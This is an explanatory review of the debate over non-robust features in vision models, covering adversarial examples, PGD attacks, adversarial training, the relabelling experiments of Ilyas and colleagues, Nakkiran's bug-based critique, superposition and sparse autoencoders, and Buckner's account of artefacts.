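# Non-robust features in vision models: whether they help generalisation, and whether there is a true feature basis

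## What non-robust features are and what the dispute is about

Non-robust features are patterns in images that help a classifier predict the right class, but that a change too small for people to notice can erase or reverse. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are altered images that look unchanged to a person but that a trained network gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. In the examples they printed for AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Their networks still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly make the digits out, but got none right after much smaller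 changes computed to cause errors.

Such changes also carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of the images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on a separate set of images. An accident of a single training run would not explain this. The cause is still disputed, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation had been widely accepted. Non-robust features are one candidate. If this account is right, networks fail on these images because they have learned real patterns in the data that people do not see.

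### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, chosen to change a model's output and kept within a size limit ε. For images, researchers often measure size by the largest change to any pixel value. A common limit is 4/255, or four steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Other researchers limit the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. Either limit approximates "too small to notice". Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues caution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain.

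The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Every classifier has a loss L, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights; an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method that does this in one step: it works out for each pixel which direction raises the loss, and moves every pixel by ε that way. PGD, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it, takes many smaller steps of size α:

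xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) )

Here y is the correct label, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit after each step. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better.

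In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This produces a robust model, while ordinary training produces a standard one. In 2017 the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, attacked classifiers of medical images with ε = 4/255. Their standard models fell to 0.04% accuracy or less, while their robust models kept between 57% and 74%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images when training images were few, but reduced it when they were plentiful.

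### Useful, robust and non-robust features

This loss of accuracy suggests that adversarial training does more than repair a defect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that standard models rely on patterns that robust models have to give up, and they gave definitions to make the proposal precise.

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that over the whole data distribution its mean is zero and its variance one. "How furry is this image" could be a feature. So could a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anybody. The scaling keeps a feature from looking better merely because someone multiplied it by ten. A feature is useful, with usefulness ρ, if

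E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images and their labels. In words, the feature tends to take the sign of the correct label. It is robustly useful if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

so that it still leans the right way after the worst allowed perturbation. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum, the greatest lower bound.) A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition and fails the second even for γ = 0: an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

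The minimum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image after seeing the image and its label. If the minimum were outside, the attacker would have to use one perturbation for the whole dataset. For a feature that adds up pixel values, with two equally common classes, that perturbation would not change the average, because it would help one class exactly as much as it hurt the other.

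In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, whereas adversarial training does. Both definitions are about the data distribution, so a feature can be useful even if no network has ever learned it. A bug, in the sense used in this debate, is instead a sensitivity of one trained classifier that reflects nothing predictive in the data.

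### A worked example

Two artificial features, loosely based on an example from Tsipras and colleagues, illustrate the definitions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" consists of 101 numbers. Feature A is the first number, which equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Feature B is the average of the other 100 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1.

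Each of those hundred numbers is a weak predictor on its own, since its sign matches the label only 58% of the time. Averaging them to get B keeps the mean at 0.2y but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. B's mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of B alone classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly, against 90% for A.

Feature A already has mean zero and variance one, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. Feature B has to be scaled first. Its variance over the whole dataset is 0.2² from the difference between the classes plus 0.1² from the noise, which is 0.05, so its standard deviation is 0.224. Its usefulness is therefore 0.2 / 0.224 = 0.89.

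Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε = 0.4. The best attack on A moves it away from the label by 0.4, which reduces its usefulness from 0.80 to 0.40. A's sign never flips, because a value of 1 only falls to 0.6. To attack B, the attacker moves all hundred numbers by 0.4 in the same direction, which moves their average from 0.2y to −0.2y. B's usefulness becomes −0.89, so it now points to the wrong class as reliably as it used to point to the right one.

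| Allowed change ε | Usefulness of A | Accuracy of A alone | Usefulness of B | Accuracy of B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.89 | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 90% | 0.45 | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 90% | −0.89 | 2.3% |

A shift of 0.4 is small compared with the ordinary spread of each number, which is 1. It still reverses B's prediction because B combines weak evidence from many numbers, and the attacker can shift them all at once. On clean inputs, B is useful. It would predict the label just as well with unlimited data, and the best possible classifier combines it with A to reach about 98.8% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on data of this kind with ε at least twice the shift in the mean, a classifier that errs on a fraction e of clean inputs can be right on at most e · p/(1 − p) of the attacked ones, where p is the reliability of A.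 With p = 0.9, the 98.8% classifier cannot exceed about 11% accuracy under attack. Someone who needs robustness does better to use A alone, which gives 90% accuracy.

B is also non-robust only when ε exceeds 0.2; at ε = 0.1 it is weakened but still counts as robust. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore always depends on which changes are allowed. Critics have found the definitions loose in other ways too, some of which Ilyas and colleagues concede. A made-up dataset also doesn't prove that photographs contain anything like B. As evidence that they do, Ilyas and colleagues relied on experiments. In the best known of these, they trained a network on adversarial images labelled with the attack's target class.

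### Two senses of "feature"

So far a feature has been a function of the image, but interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, mostly use the word for a direction in activation space. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. If the list has 512 entries, each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space may stand for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers call both the direction and the property a "feature". They suggest using the philosophical terms "vehicle" for the internal thing that represents and "content" for what it represents.

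The two senses are connected. Measuring how far an image's activations reach along a direction gives one number per image, so each direction defines a function of the image. Ilyas and colleagues themselves treat the activations of a network's last layer before the output as the features it uses. But a function can predict the label without corresponding to a direction in a given network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, but found this unsuitable because "cat" and "car" seem like features, while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. They instead used properties for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, mixtures like "cat plus car" can also count as features.

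Superposition is Elhage and colleagues' term for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can give them overlapping directions, though each feature then spills over onto others, which is called interference. One of their toy networks had to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were rare enough it arranged them as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. An input containing one feature at full strength then also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each neighbour, although neither neighbour is present. The network can filter out these weak false readings with a threshold, provided that few features occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in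 small networks trained on synthetic data. Nobody has a direct measure of superposition in real vision models, so Gorton and Lewis had to rely on proxies.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling overlapping directions apart. It is a second, simpler network trained on the activations h of the network under study. Its encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions d from a learned dictionary:

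h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here b is a constant offset, and the dictionary size m usually exceeds the number of dimensions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times a penalty on active coefficients. The experimenter chooses both m and λ, and a higher λ makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstruction worse. Researchers first used SAEs widely on language models. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), they have since applied them to vision models to recover object parts, textures and other visual attributes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone is not enough to separate them.

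Many people who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope to find a true feature basis, a single set of directions that correctly decomposes a network's representation whatever the random seed or extraction method. ("Basis" is used loosely, since the set may hold more directions than the space has dimensions.) In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a set should be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its members splits into simpler ones. They illustrate the difficulty with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, three colours and three shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them, while a larger one might have an entry for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, though most people would call the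 six entries more basic. In a related result, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that images picked out by random directions in a layer looked as meaningfully related as images picked out by single neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on a language model, changing only the random seed, and in one case only 30% of the features matched. If no set of directions is privileged, an inventory of a vision model's robust and non-robust features may depend on which dictionary the researcher trained.

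### What "useful for generalisation" can mean

"Useful" needs defining as much as "feature" does. Ilyas and colleagues use it to mean useful for classifying new images from the same distribution as the training data. Mouton and colleagues tested this on medical images. They perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the result. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network reached 59% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 11% for guessing, so non-robust features are useful by this definition. A standard model reached 88.6% on the same test and a robust one 76.1%.

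A feature may also help with other tasks or training objectives. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a feature truly useful only if it yields good representations under several learning paradigms. They consider supervised classification, contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same image), masked-image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). For each paradigm, they train an encoder and fit a linear classifier on top, then score the feature by its worst result. Non-robust features score poorly. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a pattern can predict labels well and still help little in filling in a hidden patch.

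Features that predict well on the original test set can fail on shifted data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that learns to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. It works perfectly on test images with the same layout and fails once the shapes move. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, recompressed or otherwise corrupted their test images, the ranking of their models reversed, and the robust models were more accurate on four of the five datasets. On PathMNIST, the standard model fell to 24.9%, while the robust one kept 45.8%. This counts against non-robust features, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because adversarial training may change more about a network than which features it relies on, and some of the corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, are fairly similar to the small pixel changes that robust models are trained on.

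### Three positions

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations work because classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that predict the correct class.

A second camp holds that perturbations exploit bugs and artefacts, meaning quirks of a particular network or by-products of how people make datasets and how models learn from them.

Gorton and Lewis hold the third view, that perturbations exploit superposition by causing many small interferences that add up to a large error.

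These views can all be partly true. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that use no non-robust features, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that draw on non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. Gorton and Lewis claim that superposition is at least one cause, and seriously consider that it may be the main one. An artefact may also predict the class. If one kind of object were usually photographed with one kind of camera, traces of that camera would be both an artefact and a useful feature by the definition above. The first two camps could then describe the same pixels differently while agreeing on every measurement.

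## The case that non-robust features are real patterns in the data

Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it does not push a classifier towards patterns that people can see. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, a network is working normally when an attacker changes its answer by altering an image's non-robust features, because it responds to the altered features as it would to genuine ones.

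This view would explain why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns. It also leads to two predictions. If vulnerability comes partly from the data, changing only the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. And if adversarial perturbations rewrite predictive patterns, a new network should be able to learn the classes from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues tested both predictions, mainly on CIFAR-10.

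### Changing the images and keeping the training

To test the first prediction, they needed a training set in which only robust features predict the label. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so nobody can simply delete the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter instead, taking the activations of its penultimate layer as its features. Write g(x) for the activations that an image x produces there. For each training image x with label y, they then did the following:

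1. Pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class.
2. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent until its activations come close to those of x, that is, minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ over images z, starting from z = x₀. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
3. Add the resulting image to the new training set with the label y.

Suppose x shows a ship and x₀ a dog. The finished image is labelled "ship" and produces nearly the same activations in g as x does. It may still contain traces of the dog that g does not detect, but these don't help predict the label. Because x₀ was chosen without regard to y, traces of dogs, trucks and birds appear equally under every label. The method assumes that adjusting the features in g leaves all other features unchanged, which can't be checked because nobody has access to those other features.

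The result is a feature-matched set, which Ilyas and colleagues call D_R when g comes from a robust model. As a control, they built a second set, D_NR, in the same way from a standard model. They trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images, both clean and attacked. Here ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

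| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| D_R | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| D_NR | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on D_R, without adversarial examples, kept about 48% accuracy at ε = 0.25, while the ordinary network kept 4.5%. The procedure used to make D_R cannot explain this alone, because D_NR was made the same way and the network trained on it had almost no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2%. However, Li and colleagues later found such networks largely non-robust under a stronger set of attacks.

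Even on the original figures, D_R gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Some of the shortfall comes from overfitting and some from the difference between the constructed images and real photographs. At ε = 0.25, the network kept 77% accuracy on its own training images, 62% on unseen images built by the same method, and 48% on ordinary test images.

Researchers had blamed adversarial vulnerability on features of standard training such as the optimiser, the architecture or the large number of parameters. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to commentators, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also conclude that none of these can make a network vulnerable regardless of the data, because the network trained on D_R had all of them and was still fairly robust on CIFAR-10.

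The images in D_NR, the control dataset, tend to look like the random starting image x₀, so the picture labelled "ship" still looks like a dog. A network trained on thousands of these apparently mislabelled pictures nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied g, which suggests that the images do not just encode the first network's weights. But it depended on starting from photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise, training on D_R still gave 84.1% clean accuracy, but training on D_NR gave only 45.6%, possibly because the noise-based D_NR images were too unlike real ones.

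D_NR is weak evidence about non-robust features specifically, because the matching procedure doesn't limit how much the pixels may change, and because a standard model's activations may reflect robust features too. The second experiment addresses the first problem by limiting the size of the change.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard classifier on the original data. For each training image, they chose a target class t, used PGD to perturb the image until the classifier assigned it to t, and relabelled it as t. They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

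For CIFAR-10, the change to each image was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. Each image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each number by about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. To a person, the result looks like the original picture with a wrong label.

In the random-label set, D_rand, each image's target class is drawn at random. Cat pictures therefore appear equally often under all ten labels, and visible features such as fur and whiskers do not help predict an image's label. A network that could learn only from these features would score about 10% on the test, the same as guessing.

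In the permuted-label set, D_det, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat picture is labelled "deer" and every deer picture is labelled "dog". Whiskers therefore strongly predict "deer". A network that learned all its classes from features like whiskers would call the clean test cats "deer" and score close to zero, well below guessing. The perturbation cannot prevent this, because a robust feature is by definition one that stays correlated with the true class after any allowed change. Every robust feature in D_det therefore predicts the wrong class on the test set.

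The two-feature example from the previous section behaves the same way. With ε = 0.4, the attacker moves every number towards the opposite label and then swaps the label. Feature B, the average of a hundred weak predictors, now agrees with the new label as it used to agree with the old one, and a network that learns from B is right on 97.7% of clean inputs. Feature A keeps its sign, so it disagrees with the new label nine times in ten. A network that learns from the sign of A learns the relationship between sign and label backwards and is right on only 10% of clean inputs.

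Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the large ImageNet photograph collection that they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. These are the accuracies on clean test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set (D_rand) | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted-label set (D_det) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

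The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common, so 43.7% is more than four times the accuracy of random guessing. The nine classes of Restricted ImageNet are very unequal. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original ImageNet categories, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58% on a test set with equal numbers from each category. The permuted-label network probably didn't get its 64.4% that way, because the most common label in its training set was the one that the rule assigns to dog pictures, and always predicting that label would have been wrong on almost every test image.

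In one of several checks that support the CIFAR-10 figures, Ilyas and colleagues rescored the permuted-label network, counting an answer as right if it matched the shifted label (so "deer" for a cat). It scored 16.2% this way, against 43.7% for the true labels. Visible features had some influence on the network, but less than the perturbations did.

They also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against a robust model. Changes of this size rarely alter a robust model's prediction, so they should add little that predicts the target class. The network trained on the permuted-label set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if it had learned from the visible content. With random labels the score was 25.2%, which is above chance, possibly because some robust information leaked into the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues give this possible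 leakage as a main reason for building the permuted-label set.

Years of research on CIFAR-10 might have produced methods that suit its particular test images, so the last check used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected. The random-label network scored 55% on it, and the permuted-label network scored 44%.

### World 1 and World 2

Engstrom and colleagues present the argument from these results as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit bugs that a better network would not have. A network may have these bugs because it overfitted a limited number of training images. In World 2, adversarial examples exploit features that help classify new images, so a network that ignored those features would lose accuracy.

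The relabelling experiment should give different results in the two worlds. Suppose World 1 is right and a classifier gives a large weight to some quantity f(x) that is useless on natural photographs. An attacker can make the classifier output either class by making f slightly positive or slightly negative. In the relabelled training set, f matches the label very well, and a new network learns to rely on it. But f carries no information about the class on clean test images, so the new network should score at chance if its training labels were random, and below chance if they followed the permutation and it also learned visible features.

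The networks trained on the relabelled images classified clean photographs far better than chance, so at least some of the patterns PGD added also occur in natural images and predict their class. Because the changes stayed within ε, Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these patterns are non-robust. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the networks could not have learned the true classes from the relabelled images in any other way. Critics have mostly challenged this assumption, arguing that faint robust features leak into the perturbations or that the new network only copies the old one.

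The claim is narrower than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests. Engstrom and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and they cite earlier theoretical work in which vulnerability arises from overfitting or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They also allow that the dataset may not be solely responsible, because it may contain a useful non-robust feature that only certain architectures can learn.

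Ilyas and colleagues claim that fixing bugs will not be enough to prevent adversarial attacks. Even without any irrelevant sensitivities, a network could still rely on non-robust features, and an attacker could still change them. They draw a similar lesson for interpretability. Some methods make explanations of a network's decisions cleaner by favouring patterns that look sensible to people. If the network uses patterns that mean nothing to people, these methods hide part of what it is doing.

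### Repeating the experiment

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, is a critic of the broader reading, but he reran the permuted-label experiment with ordinary PGD and also got accuracy above chance. He used a smaller network (a ResNet-18 where the original was a ResNet-50), larger perturbations and 10 attack steps instead of 100. His figures were lower than the original ones:

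| Limit on the perturbation | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |

The finding held up in the sense that both true-label scores are well above the 10% expected from guessing, and even further above what a network would get by learning only the visible content. However, under the per-pixel limit the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Engstrom and colleagues cite the permuted-label set as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones, but in the results Nakkiran reports, this preference depends on the attack.

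*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that had been perturbed towards other classes and labelled as those classes, leaving out all pictures of cats. Some of the remaining pictures were perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat", but none showed a cat. The network still recognised cats in clean test photographs, having learned about them from the perturbations. It failed on frogs, because the missing cat pictures were the ones that would have been labelled "frog". It tended to call clean frogs "trucks", because it had also learned from what the pictures showed, and the frog pictures had been labelled "truck" in training.

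Mouton and colleagues replicated the finding on medical images, using five datasets that each came from a different imaging technique. For both the original classifier and the new one, they used a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network from 2016, on every dataset. Their work makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to CIFAR-10, but it does not show how large the effect would be in vision transformers or in models trained on much larger collections of images.

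### Learning from detail that people cannot see

All of these experiments find non-robust features by attacking a trained network, so the attack itself may have created the patterns. Experiments with image frequencies avoid this problem. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low frequencies are broad waves that give patches of colour, and high frequencies are rapid waves that give fine detail. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail, so whatever a network learns from the filtered image was already in the photograph.

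*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs after severe filtering of this kind. The filtered images were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make them visible in print. The networks still reached about 50% accuracy on a task with a thousand classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. With the opposite filter, which reduced the photographs to blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

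This is good evidence for the first half of the thesis, that photographs contain predictive patterns people hardly see, but less direct evidence that those patterns are non-robust. A small perturbation should easily overwrite such faint patterns, but the experiment measured accuracy after filtering, not perturbation. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* says only that a connection with the features found by Ilyas and colleagues seems likely. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as a complement to their own.

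The experiment also does not establish that ordinary networks use such detail when they have the whole image, but *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) provides evidence that some do. On CIFAR-10 test images stripped of all but their lowest frequencies, a standard network's accuracy fell to 18.6%, while a network trained with a penalty that steered it towards low frequencies kept 78.3%. The blurred images therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, but the standard network depended on the missing detail. An adversarially trained network was also more accurate than the standard one, as expected if adversarial training discourages reliance on faint detail. The dependence was much weaker on ImageNet-scale images, at least under the filter used there. The standard network lost only about 7% and the penalised one about 1%.

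## The case that adversarial perturbations exploit bugs and artefacts

The relabelling experiments don't rule out another kind of adversarial example, which changes a network's answer without adding anything that predicts the new class. Nakkiran made such examples from nearly every image he attacked.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

PGD may change an image by adding features that really correlate with the target class while also exploiting quirks of the classifier under attack. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the steps that raise the classifier's confidence in "plane" may also make the picture slightly bluer. Another part of each step may exploit a quirk of this classifier's weights that has nothing to do with planes. A network later trained on the perturbed images can learn from the blue even if the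 quirk was the main reason the first network was fooled.

To get the quirks alone, Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack searches for a change that moves the first network to the target class while the other ten keep the correct label. A pattern that really predicted "plane" should affect the ten as well, so the search tends to avoid such patterns. He then tried the images on yet another ResNet-18, newly trained, which had played no part in the attack. The percentages show how often each network gave the target class:

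| Attack | Limit on the change | Network under attack | Newly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 8/255 per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The new network almost never shared the first network's weakness, even though only the original ten networks constrained the search. The perturbations therefore seem to exploit bugs specific to one trained network.

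Nakkiran also used the new perturbations to build a permuted-label training set, in which cats are labelled "deer". A network trained on this set scored 2.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images when the perturbations had a per-pixel limit and 2.8% when they had a Euclidean limit. Sets made with ordinary PGD had given scores well above the 10% expected from guessing. When he counted the shifted labels as correct, the scores were 75.9% and 70.8%. The network had learned to associate visible features of cats, such as whiskers, with the label "deer", and it applied that label to clean photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues had seen nearly the same result with perturbations computed against a robust model.

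The low scores don't quite prove that the perturbations contained no useful features. The attack also favours changes that raise the ten other networks' confidence in the correct label, so it may have strengthened faint features of the original class. In the relabelled set those features come with the wrong label, and a network that learned from them would do worse on clean images than one that ignored the perturbations. The visible content also predicts the shifted label so well that training puts little pressure on a new network to learn subtler features. Random labels would have removed that predictive signal, but Nakkiran reported results only for permuted labels. The transfer figures are better evidence because they don't depend on which features a new network tends to learn.

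The experiment also allowed larger changes to each image. A Euclidean length of 2.5 is five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and a larger limit gives an attacker more quirks to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that such perturbations exist for almost every image at these sizes, but not how common they are at smaller sizes.

Nakkiran concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also say the result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network could not learn the true classes. This support is weaker than it seems, because the attack selects against perturbations that make other networks predict the target class, and that design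 choice could easily cause both the failure to transfer and the failure to learn.

### Fragility from wrong labels

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a network can have bugs, but it does not show where they come from. Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" task illustrates one possible origin. The task is to distinguish white images from black ones, each the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. White pixels have the value +1 and black pixels −1, with random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction added to each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong.

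A classifier can solve this task by taking the sign of the sum of the pixels. Even with the noise, every pixel of a white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker who can change each pixel by less than 0.9 cannot push the sum below zero. Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features vacuous, and says that this dataset has no such features under any reasonable definition based on the data distribution alone.

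He nevertheless got a very fragile network. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. That change is little more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

The reason is that about 1,000 of the 10,000 images have the wrong label, including roughly 500 white images labelled "black". Only the pixel noise distinguishes these from the other white images, so the network can fit their labels only by making its output depend on that noise. Its output then has to change steeply between almost identical images, which requires a high Lipschitz constant (a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes). Without the noise, the mislabelled white images would be identical to the correctly labelled ones,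 and no network could fit both.

Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel, so once the network has memorised a single white image as "black", an attacker can turn any other white image into that one by changing each pixel by at most 0.2. No network that has memorised the wrong labels can therefore be robust at ε = 0.2, although the sum of the pixels stays reliable almost up to 0.9. The measured figure of 0.01 is twenty times smaller, so the way this network fitted the noise must have made it much less robust than memorising alone requires.

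Nakkiran found that stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. This suggests that the network learned the sensible rule first and became fragile later, while fitting the errors.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the squares as a demonstration of something theorists had already proved possible. They also pointed out that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting. They took this as further evidence that the training data matter, since the same kind of network, trained the same way, can be robust or fragile depending on the labels.

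The feature-matched set D_R gives some indication of how much of ordinary classifiers' vulnerability comes from wrong labels. Each image in D_R keeps the label of the photograph whose activations it reproduces, so D_R also contains any wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Yet the network trained on D_R was considerably more robust than one trained on the photographs, at least under the attacks that Ilyas and colleagues used. If memorised wrong labels were the main cause of vulnerability on CIFAR-10, training on D_R should not have helped that much. This inference is not certain, because the robust model that supplied the activations may already have classified some mislabelled photographs according to their wrong labels.

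The network trained on the squares was easy to fool, even though the data's only useful features were robust. This undermines the hope, which the work of Ilyas and colleagues might encourage, that a network would be safe if its training data contained only robust features.

### Patterns that are predictive and still artefacts

Bugs have no predictive value on natural images, so they cannot explain how networks trained on relabelled PGD images came to recognise real photographs, but artefacts might. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the debate wrongly limited non-robust features to being either accumulated noise, as critics held, or patterns inherent in the data, as defenders held. He adds a third option, artefacts, by which he means systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an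 instrument interacts with the world.

The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a naive listener would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed. The shift in pitch carries real information about the train's motion, so someone who understands the Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed, as weather forecasters do with approaching storms.

Buckner's closest analogy to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves of different frequencies. If the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level just after the jump, by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. Engineers can therefore use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but not to tell how high the signal goes.

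Whether the overshoot counts as a defect depends on what the engineer wants. In a recording of a heartbeat, Buckner suggests, it could help someone measuring heart rate to separate the phases of each beat, but it could cause a dangerous error for someone using the recorded voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Buckner uses "artefact" to mean both an unwanted pattern, which depends partly on the engineer's purpose, and a pattern that the processing creates, which does not. Experiments can test only the second sense.

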